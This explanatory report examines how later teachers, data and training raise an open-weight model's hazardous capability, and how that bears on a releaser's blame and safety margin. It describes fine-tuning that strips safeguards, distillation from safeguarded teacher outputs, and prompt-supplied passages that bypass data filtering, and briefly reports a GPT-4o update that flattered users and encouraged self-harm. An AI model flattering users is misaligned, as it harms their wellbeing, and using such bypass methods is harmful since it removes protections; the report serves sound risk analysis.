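# Attributing an open model's later capability to its released weights or to later teachers and data

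## Released weights, later teachers and the releaser's margin

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output for a given input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on the release of such models, describes them as capturing what a model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers without the developer's permission or knowledge, and can also change it. The developer that publishes the weights is the releaser, and anyone who trains them further is a modifier.

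An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases omit the training code and the datasets. A modifier can still start from the weights alone, and so avoid the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model from nothing. The modifier then only has to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on additional data. People fine-tune open models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Fine-tuning can also be used for harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that later users can strip out a model's safeguards or add harmful capabilities that it did not have.

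In distillation, a less capable model (the student) trains on answers, reasoning, probabilities or judgements from a more capable model (the teacher) so that its outputs become more like the teacher's. The teacher may not exist yet when the releaser publishes the student's weights. The same weights can therefore be trained into a more dangerous model each time a better teacher or dataset appears.

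When an open model is released, a stronger model that could teach it is likely to exist already, with more capable ones to follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models only several months behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Bengio and colleagues estimate the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

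### Hazard thresholds and margins

Developers test models for their ability to help with serious harms, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A hazard score is the result of such a test. A hazard threshold is the score at which unrestricted availability becomes unacceptable. The margin is how far below that threshold a releaser keeps a model's score at release, to allow for later increases.

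Large AI companies already use thresholds in their policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments: if a model's tested capability crosses a stated level, the company must apply stated safeguards, which may include withholding the model from the public. Many of those safeguards assume that the company controls access and can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. A closed model can therefore be quite capable and still give a malicious user little help. These controls don't work on a downloaded copy, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that an open model crosses a given threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that developers must set the margin of safety differently for open weights. It also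 observes that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open models.

Evaluators must also choose which capability to score. An unmodified model may do badly on a hazard test only because it refuses to answer, and someone modifying the model can train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what they call the upper envelope, the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights by fine-tuning. Developers usually estimate it through malicious fine-tuning, in which they train their own model before release to be as capable as possible in a dangerous domain.

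OpenAI gave its gpt-oss models further training to estimate their worst-case risks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this training raised performance, especially in biology, but on average left the models below OpenAI's closed model o3. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a related study of the company's two Inkling models. The company trained variants to comply with harmful requests, found that they gave no new help with weapons or cyber tasks, and judged them comparable to open models already in circulation. Such tests are more useful than testing the shipped model alone, but a developer can run them only with the teachers, data and methods available at the time. Thinking Machines describes no allowance for teachers that did not yet exist. Its comparison with other open models instead concerns the release's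 marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds over a stated baseline.

A releaser has some influence over how much a model's capabilities grow after release. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of a model's original training data made the model over ten times more resistant to learning hazardous biological capabilities through later fine-tuning than safeguards added after training did. Two models with the same hazard score on release day may therefore need different margins, because one is easier to fine-tune for dangerous skills. It is unsettled how much filtering helps in practice. Casper and colleagues note that one implementation was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers applied it to gpt-oss, and suspect that results depend heavily on the details.

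### Responsibility after a harm and allowance before release

Suppose a modifier trains an open model on a later teacher's outputs, and someone uses the result to cause a disaster. People will ask who is responsible: the releaser, the modifier, the company that runs or publishes the teacher (the teacher provider), or the person who used the finished model. Years earlier, before publishing the weights, the releaser faced a separate question about how much growth in capability it had to allow for. Answering one question does not settle the other, though discussions of open models often treat them as one.

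Responsibility concerns a past harm involving a particular modifier and teacher, and it depends largely on conduct: what each party knew or intended, what a licence or a law permitted, and what precautions were reasonable. The margin is about what people the releaser cannot name may do in the future, using teachers that nobody has built yet. Conduct matters to the margin only so far as it affects how likely people are to make and use a dangerous version.

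How much blame a releaser bears for a harm can easily differ from how much allowance it should have made for later gains in capability. Suppose a modifier breaks the releaser's licence and the teacher provider's terms of service to build a model for weapons work. Most people would lay most of the blame on the modifier, but the finished model would be just as dangerous. If the releaser could foresee that somebody would build it, the modifier's guilt was no reason to ignore the possibility. Engineers design bridges to bear some overloaded lorries even though overloading is illegal. Conversely, a releaser that hid alarming test results may bear heavy responsibility for a harm that required no further training and that no allowance for later gains would have prevented.

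An inquiry may also assign a fifth of the blame to the releaser and the rest to others, but the public still faces the danger from the modified model's whole capability. If the releaser's margin covers only a fifth of the growth in capability, the other four fifths are uncovered unless someone else can prevent that growth.

Published work leaves both questions open. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear who should answer for a model that someone has modified for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to long supply chains, in which an open model passes through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions. Tse and colleagues go further than most on the allowance before release. They would permit full publication only where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and its potential later modifications. They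 would judge this by weighing together the setting in which people will use the model, the actors who might misuse it, the capability those actors could extract, and society's capacity to withstand the harm. They offer no rule for how many years of progress to allow for, or for whether a better teacher's contribution should count against the releaser.

A rule that divides a gain in capability between the released weights and later teachers and data can be used to assign responsibility for the gain. It can also be used to set the releaser's margin, by requiring the releaser to leave room only for the part attributed to it. This second use needs a separate argument, because a releaser could have a duty to plan for later growth when deciding whether to publish, even if it is not to blame for that growth.

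### Why irreversibility makes the margin urgent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not recall and that had over three million monthly downloads when they wrote. Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can keep using it and post it elsewhere. The releaser also cannot force users to install a fixed version.

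Publishing weights is irreversible, so the releaser has to set any margin for later capability growth before it publishes. Irreversibility matters much less for responsibility, which courts and regulators can take up years later. The developer of a closed model can retest it whenever a better dataset or training method appears, and tighten access if the score has risen. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change in training data, training methods or the tools a model can use. With published weights, a new test may still give a useful warning, but it comes too late to affect the release decision. If a model proves unacceptable after publication, their framework offers only responses in the wider world, such as stronger defences.

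One capable modifier is enough to use up the margin. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users, who do not alter weights; skilled developers; professional engineering teams; and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Ordinary users do not need the others' skills to obtain an unsafe version, because a professional team can train one and post it for everyone to download. The releaser therefore has to consider the best training that anyone is likely to carry out and share, which may be far beyond what a typical user could manage.

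A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterward, so delaying release lets it see some of the later teachers and datasets before it commits. The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then access widened, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. But delay postpones the benefits of open weights for researchers and for people defending computer systems, and new teachers will still appear after the weights are published, whenever that is.

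### An invented example

The numbers in the following table are invented to show how the competing answers differ. The hazard test is scored from 0 to 100, and the hazard threshold is 60. The substitute is the set of open weights the modifier would have used if the release had not happened.

| Condition | Released weights | Substitute | Later teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 30 | not needed | – |
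| After the best training possible on release day | 40 | 36 | – |
| Two years later, with later public data and methods but no stronger teacher | 48 | 43 | – |
| Two years later, with the same data and methods and a later teacher | 65 | 58 | – |
| Teacher without its safeguards | – | – | 80 |
| Help that users get from the teacher with its safeguards on | – | – | 20 |

On release day the model looks fairly safe. It scores 30 as shipped, and a thorough malicious fine-tuning test would raise that to 40, still 20 points below the threshold. Two years of public progress add 8 points, bringing the score to 48. The released weights pass 60 only with the later teacher. The post-release gain, the rise in the hazard score from the model as shipped to the later modified version, is 35 points. A modifier could have obtained 10 of those points on release day.

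The teacher needs two scores because its safeguards hide most of what it can do. Someone who asks it directly for dangerous help gets help that scores only 20, but in this hypothetical example a modifier can still gather enough useful material from it to raise a student to 65. The substitute ends at 58, just under the threshold. Real tests would give ranges instead of the single figures in the table. The example keeps the threshold at 60, but it might also move over two years. Tse and colleagues hold that whether a capability is acceptable depends on how well society can absorb the harm at the time.

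How much of the gain belongs to the release depends on the counterfactual, the comparison case in which one contribution is absent or replaced. Removing the later teacher means comparing the result of 65 with 48, which the same released weights reach after two years of public data and methods alone. Removing the release means comparing 65 with 58, which the substitute reaches after training with the same data and teacher. Under shared responsibility, the gain is divided among the suppliers of the weights, the teacher and the data by comparing results with and without each contribution. The divided gain includes any interaction, the part that appears only when particular weights are combined with a particular teacher.

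## How later teachers and data raise the capability of released weights

In the invented example, a later teacher raises the released weights' score by 17 points, from 48 to 65. The teacher can produce this gain only through training, either by supplying text for the student model to reproduce or by giving feedback on the student's own output.

CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, divides training into two phases and notes that distillation can contribute to both (CNAS, 2026). In pre-training, a model learns language, facts and general patterns by predicting what comes next in a very large collection of text. Post-training refines the model and includes supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

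### Drawing out an ability or adding knowledge

Further training can draw out a latent ability or add new knowledge. An ability is latent when the released weights already contain it but the model gives the right answer rarely, only for an unusual prompt, or not at all because the developer trained it to refuse. Training adds knowledge when it teaches a fact or method that the weights previously held in no usable form. Lu (2025) makes a similar distinction between stages of training in *On-Policy Distillation*: pre-training teaches general capacities, a middle stage imparts knowledge of a particular field, and post-training elicits behaviour such as following instructions or working through mathematics problems.

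The amount of training needed to bring out a capability is a clue to whether it was already in the released weights or came from later teachers and data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to make open models resist tampering and finds that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo them. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.) Training that brief could hardly teach a model virology from scratch, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights despite the safeguard. The paper quotes a finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities in place.

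Training on a teacher's outputs can both draw out what the released weights already contain and add something new, so the line between the two is blurry. For example, a model may know ten facts separately but never combine them. A teacher that demonstrates the combination draws out those facts and adds the method for combining them.

Whether an ability was latent in the released weights or added by a teacher is a separate question from whether a modifier could have achieved it on release day. In the example, some of the 10 points available on release day may be knowledge that a teacher of the time would have added. Some of the 17 points that depend on the later teacher may be ability that was in the released weights for two years before anyone could draw it out. Holding the releaser responsible for everything latent in the weights will therefore give a different answer from holding it responsible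 for everything achievable on release day.

### Training on answers and on reasoning

In the simplest method, a modifier collects questions with the teacher's finished answers and trains the student to give those answers a higher probability. At each step, the student predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher produced more likely.

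The teacher supplies the answer's content, including which facts appear and in what order. The released weights must already contain the language and most of the background that the answer relies on. For example, if a student model cannot do algebra and a modifier trains it on a thousand equations paired only with the value of x, it may learn those thousand values and little that helps it solve other equations.

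A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate steps a model generates before its answer. Training on traces uses the same procedure, but the student learns to reproduce the steps as well as the answer. It then only has to get from each step to the next, which is easier than going straight from question to answer, but it has to stay coherent over much longer texts.

OpenAI hides its models' exact reasoning traces and shows users a summary. On 20 November 2026 it published an internal study of how much the hidden reasoning adds when a student model is trained on a teacher's output. In the study, described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, every training run began from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what users normally see: final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's interactions with tools. The other had access to the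 teacher's exact reasoning. The training material came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the study.

After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. After that, the student trained on the exact reasoning did better only at the highest inference budget tested (the amount of computation a model may use while answering), and the other student did better at lower budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports more loosely that the advantage persisted at higher budgets, and omits the reversal at lower ones. Training on exact reasoning may teach the student to reason at greater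 length, which helps only when the budget is large enough for it to finish, but the published results don't establish this.

Both versions started from identical weights, so the difference between them comes from the training material. The study compares two kinds of material from one teacher and includes no version trained without a teacher, so it does not measure the teacher's whole contribution. OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive cyber capability. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the evidence for it after reinforcement learning comes from a single budget. However, that budget matters most for a worst-case hazard score, since a well-funded attacker can pay for the computation.

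Even when a developer hides a model's reasoning traces, others can still train on its visible answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one hazardous domain, training an open model on outputs allowed by a stronger model's safeguards closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

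### Training on probabilities, and when a stronger teacher stops helping

A finished answer shows only the tokens the teacher produced. At each position, the teacher also calculated a probability for every other token in its vocabulary. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and "banana" almost nothing. Training a student on these probabilities, rather than on the text alone, also teaches it that Sydney is a far more sensible mistake than "banana". In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) list this extra information about wrong answers among several proposed explanations of why distillation works, and say that researchers have not agreed on one.

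With this method, the teacher supplies its full probability distribution over tokens. Anyone running a published teacher can read that distribution directly, but a company selling access to a closed teacher can withhold it. The student must use the same token vocabulary as the teacher, or whoever is modifying the student must convert between the two vocabularies. The student also needs enough capacity to imitate the distribution, which limits how good a teacher is worth using.

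Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured that limit. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token of real text, so that lower is better. From the results they fitted a formula for the student's loss $L_S$:

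$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens used to distill it. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants the researchers estimated from their experiments.

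The formula adds a penalty for imperfect imitation to the teacher's loss. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, and the penalty disappears for a student with unlimited size and training. The factor $1/L_T^{c_0}$ grows as the teacher gets better, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The middle bracket compares how well the teacher and student learn, and adjusts the formula depending on which is the stronger learner. The teacher's size and training data don't appear separately because Busbridge and colleagues found that they affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

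Improving the teacher therefore has two opposite effects. It lowers the first term and raises the penalty. When the teacher is much the stronger learner, the middle bracket is close to 1. If $K$ stands for the last bracket with its exponent, the student's loss is then roughly $L_T + K/L_T^{c_0}$, which is lowest when

$$L_T = (c_0 K)^{1/(1+c_0)}$$

Below that value, further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. The following figures use invented constants, with $c_0 = 2$, $K = 4$ for a small student and $K = 1$ for a larger one.

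| Teacher's loss | Small student's loss | Larger student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.44 | 3.11 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 3.28 | 1.94 |

The small student does best with the middling teacher and worse with the best one, while the larger student keeps improving as its teacher gets better. In the real experiments, too, larger students did best with teachers that had lower loss. Busbridge and colleagues stress that the gap is in the capacity to learn, which includes how easily training can find a good solution, and that a difference in size is only a special case.

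The capacity gap gives a releaser only limited protection. It makes gains level off, but a modifier can still get the earlier gains by choosing an older or weaker teacher that suits the student better. A releaser has some reason to expect later teachers to become less useful if the released weights are small, but less reason if they are large, because a larger model can learn more from a better teacher.

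Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with enough data or computation, ordinary training on text always matched or beat distillation. When data or computation is limited, a teacher makes learning more efficient, provided that the teacher already exists or will have other uses. Modifiers usually meet that condition, because someone else has paid to train the teacher. How essential the teacher is to a gain therefore depends partly on how much other data exists. A modifier could replace the teacher with public textbooks, at some extra cost, if a subject has thousands of them, but the teacher may be the only practical source on a subject that almost nobody has written about.

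The formula predicts losses to within about 1% in the experiments that produced it, but it is an approximation. With positive constants, it always puts the student's loss above the teacher's, yet some students ended with a lower loss than their teachers. It also describes students that learned from a teacher during pre-training, whereas a modifier starts with weights that are already extensively trained. The formula predicts loss on ordinary web text, which may fall steadily while a score for a particular dangerous skill jumps or stays flat, so its constants can't be carried over to a hazard test. The general pattern, in which the benefit of a better teacher depends on the student's capacity to learn, is more likely to hold.

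### Teachers as graders and setters of tasks

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score the student's attempts. A modifier doesn't need a teacher for this when a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that must pass certain tests. Essays and research plans can't be checked this way, but a stronger model can grade them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out that a grader's explanation can convey much more than its score, including the grader's criteria and how it recognises mistakes. A teacher can also produce the tasks.

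A single score for a whole attempt gives the student little information. A thousand-token solution with a slip on line three gets the same zero as one that is nonsense throughout. In on-policy distillation, which Lu describes, the student still learns from its own attempts, but the teacher gives dense feedback on which parts were good or bad. This takes far less computation than learning from final scores.

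A student learning from scores alone must already succeed some of the time. If it gets one attempt in a thousand right and makes eight attempts at each task, its chance of at least one success on a given task is about 0.8%, so training has nothing to reinforce on about 99% of tasks. A teacher can help by setting easier tasks first, so that the student succeeds often enough to learn and can progress to harder ones. The student still has to find the solutions itself, with the teacher contributing the order of the tasks.

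Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its weights already contain. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They gave each model many attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and tasks involving images. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. With k set to 1, it measures how reliable a model is, and with k in the hundreds, it roughly indicates what the model can do at all.

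The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate at one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

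Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the pattern, since a model with hundreds of tries may reach the right number by accident. They read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in one set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution reached the answer through correct reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is much less of a concern because a solution has to pass every test.

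Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, by comparing a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters to a version trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The distilled version did better at every number of attempts, so it could solve problems that the original could not solve even with many tries. They infer that it learned new patterns of reasoning from the teacher. In the terms used here, distillation had added to the model's latent ability, whereas reinforcement learning had drawn it out.

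This comparison covers only one distilled model and one subject, so it doesn't show what a different teacher or student would give. The reinforcement learning result is broader, but the models were small or mid-sized by later standards, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would surpass the original model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning on tasks in a planned order can extend reasoning beyond the base model's capacity.

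If the right curriculum does extend the range of problems a model can solve, someone modifying released weights could add ability without copying a stronger model's answers. That would weaken the case that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the released weights already had.

 

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more dangerous even if it adds no new abilities. A model that finds a working method once in 500 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt works. Training the model to produce that method on the first attempt removes this obstacle. The obstacle is greater for laboratory protocols than for programs, because a computer can test hundreds of programs in minutes and nobody can check hundreds of protocols that way. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore bear on where an ability came from, but they give a releaser no reason to leave the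 improvement out of its margin. If *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* is right, the margin also has to cover new abilities that reinforcement learning adds.

### When the released weights lack the hazardous knowledge

A developer can remove hazardous material before pre-training to try to leave nothing dangerous in the model to draw out later. O'Brien and colleagues ran the filtering experiment behind the tenfold figure in the Singapore Consensus. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some using the full collection of documents and others using a filtered one. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words connected with biological threats, or 8.42% of the pre-training documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to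 a second program, which restored those it classified as harmless based on their content.

The researchers tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce their general abilities.

To try to restore the missing knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the models on scientific text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Since encyclopedia articles could not have taught the missing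 biology, the models with circuit breaking must already have had it. This contrast is among the clearest published demonstrations of the difference between latent and absent knowledge.

The experiment tested the filtered models' resistance only up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.05% of what they saw in pre-training. Each run took around 17 hours on two specialised processors, and a well-funded modifier could do much more fine-tuning. The fine-tuning text was existing scientific writing, so the experiment does not show how the models would respond to lessons prepared for them by a strong teacher. Multiple-choice questions also do not measure whether someone could carry out a dangerous project with a model's help.

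Putting the relevant information in the prompt bypassed the filter without any further training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a thousand questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could read the facts they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

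The researchers add that the extra danger may be small, because a person who can find the right passage for the model could also read it without the model's help. That is persuasive for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so for a task that requires someone to find, understand and combine dozens of papers, which is where a capable model would help most. In that case the documents supply the hazardous facts, and the released weights supply the ability to use them. Filtering the training data removes hazardous facts from the model but leaves this ability, which grows more valuable as better documents and search tools appear.

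## Measuring the separate contributions of weights, teacher and data

Testing a model before and after training measures its gain, but not how much of that gain depends on the weights, the teacher or the training questions. In the invented example, the later teacher adds 17 points to the released weights and 15 to the substitute, so most of what the teacher adds would have been available with either model. Finding this out requires testing the substitute as well as the released weights.

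### The crossed experiment

A researcher can separate the contributions with a crossed experiment, using several base models (weights as they stood before the training under study) and several teachers. The researcher trains a separate copy of each base model on each teacher's outputs and, as a control, trains another copy of each base model similarly but without a teacher. The researcher uses the same prompts and the same amount of computation for every copy, then gives them all the same test.

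The smallest version has two bases and one teacher. The scores here are invented.

| | Without teacher | With teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Base B | 20 | 65 | 45 |

Let $Y_{A0}$ be base A's score without the teacher and $Y_{A1}$ its score with the teacher, and likewise for B. The main effect of the teacher is its average gain over the bases:

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{A1}-Y_{A0}) + (Y_{B1}-Y_{B0})\right] = 42.5$$

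The main effect of the weights is the average advantage of B over A:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{B0}-Y_{A0}) + (Y_{B1}-Y_{A1})\right] = 12.5$$

The interaction is the difference between the two gains:

$$I = (Y_{B1}-Y_{B0}) - (Y_{A1}-Y_{A0}) = 45 - 40 = 5$$

If the interaction is zero, the teacher adds the same number of points to either base. For the released weights and the substitute it is 17 − 15, or 2 points. In a larger grid, each pairing of a base $b$ with a teacher $t$ has its own interaction term, which is the part of its score that the averages for that base and that teacher do not predict:

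$$I_{bt} = Y_{bt} - \bar{Y}_{b} - \bar{Y}_{t} + \bar{Y}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{b}$ is the base's average over all teachers, $\bar{Y}_{t}$ is the teacher's average over all bases, and $\bar{Y}$ is the average of the whole grid.

A main effect is an average over whichever models the researcher chose to include. If the researcher adds a base that can barely learn, the teacher's main effect falls, even though the teacher hasn't changed. A releaser worried about a particular set of weights should therefore look at the results for those weights before the averages.

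Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because each one combines the errors of four scores. If every score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the teacher's gain on one base has a standard error of about 2.8 points and the interaction has a standard error of 4. The 5-point interaction in the table would then be hard to tell from zero. Training each pairing several times reduces the problem, but few researchers can afford this for large models.

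The researcher can add data as a third factor by repeating the grid with a different set of questions or documents and comparing the scores of models with the same weights and teacher.

### Choosing the controls

When a researcher compares a student with the base model it started from, the measured gain includes effects of training that don't depend on the teacher, such as learning the answer format used in the test. A stricter control is to train the student on its own outputs. The student and the teacher answer the same questions, and the researcher filters both sets of answers by the same rule. The researcher then trains one fresh copy of the student on each set, using equal numbers of examples. Any difference between the two copies then comes from whose answers they were trained on.

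This control is weaker when the filter keeps only correct answers, because a student rarely solves the hardest questions and its own training set will therefore be easier than the teacher's. The researcher can restrict both sets to questions that both models solved, but that removes the questions where a teacher may help most.

*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind in chemistry. The student was an 8-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers filtered the teacher's data in the same way as the data for a student that learned from itself, and cut it to the same size. Training on the larger teacher's data raised one of the student's three chemistry scores by 6.48 points over the original model, but lowered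 the other two by about 4 and 5 points. Data from a specialist built on the student's own base gave better results overall. Without that alternative, the researchers might have attributed the 6.48-point gain to the teacher's greater strength.

Datasets with equal numbers of examples may still contain unequal amounts of text. One teacher may write 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each problem and another 8,000, so a fair comparison also has to match total tokens, or at least report results both ways. The student models also need equal budgets during testing. In OpenAI's study of hidden reasoning, the ranking of two students depended on that budget.

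New questions can have a larger effect than a new teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) kept the base and the teacher fixed and varied the source of the training questions, with 31,600 examples for each student. Among the sources of programming questions, the best produced a student that averaged 38.8 across eight tests of mathematics, code and science, while the worst produced one that averaged 21.6. If a modifier changed the teacher and improved the questions at the same time, an investigator who looked only at the teacher could credit the teacher with much of that 17-point difference.

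A model may also have written some of a dataset's questions. Guha and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write some of their questions and to select the hardest programming questions. A full account of such a dataset would have to include that model as a contributor, although it wrote none of the answers.

### One teacher and six bases: the DeepSeek-R1 models

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports fine-tuning six open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. Four were Qwen models and two were Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base by reinforcement learning, without R1's outputs. The table gives the average percentage of questions that each model answered correctly in one attempt. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

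| Base | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1's outputs | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1's outputs | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1's outputs | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1's outputs | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
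| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1's outputs | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The first six rows show how much the result depends on the weights when the teacher stays the same. The students' AIME scores range from 28.9 to 72.6, but the students differ in more than size. The two smallest Qwen bases were specialised for mathematics, the larger Llama had already been instruction-tuned, and DeepSeek set a different initial learning rate for each base. The 7-billion Qwen student scores 5 points higher than the 8-billion Llama student on AIME and 2 points lower on LiveCodeBench, which may reflect the Qwen base's specialisation more than a general difference between the two families.

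Comparing the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B comes closest to isolating the teacher's contribution. The version trained on R1's outputs by supervised fine-tuning scores higher than the version trained by reinforcement learning, by 25.6 points on AIME, 17.0 on LiveCodeBench, 7.1 on GPQA Diamond and 2.7 on MATH-500. Because the training methods also differ, these gaps combine the effect of R1's outputs with that of the method. A control trained by supervised fine-tuning on its own answers would have separated the two. The fine-tuned version's lead probably does not come from more training. It went through its 800,000 examples two or three times, while the reinforcement learning run made more than five million attempts (over 10,000 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 questions).

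Those examples also came from sources other than R1. DeepSeek took the reasoning examples from an intermediate version of the model and, where it sampled several answers to a question, kept the correct ones. About 200,000 further examples were unrelated to reasoning, and DeepSeek produced them with the methods and some of the data it had used for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The "teacher" in this experiment therefore consists of at least two models, a choice of questions, a filter and some human checking.

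The interaction needs four scores, and the paper never supplies all four. Take AIME, with Qwen2.5-32B and the larger Llama as the two bases. The missing score is the one Llama would have reached through the same reinforcement learning without R1. If that score is $x$, the interaction is

$$I = (72.6 - 47.0) - (70.0 - x) = x - 44.4$$

If Llama had reached 30 by itself, the interaction would be −14.4, and R1 would have helped Llama more than Qwen. If it had reached 60, the interaction would be +15.6, and R1 would have helped Qwen more. The paper gives no evidence for either score over the other. Any pair of bases that leaves out Qwen2.5-32B lacks two scores. R1 is also the only teacher, so the results can't show whether the bases would have finished in the same order with a different one.

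DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model without a teacher, and it scored 22.3% on AIME. But that model started from Qwen2-Math-7B, an earlier generation than the base of the 7-billion-parameter student in the table, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the teacher's effect.

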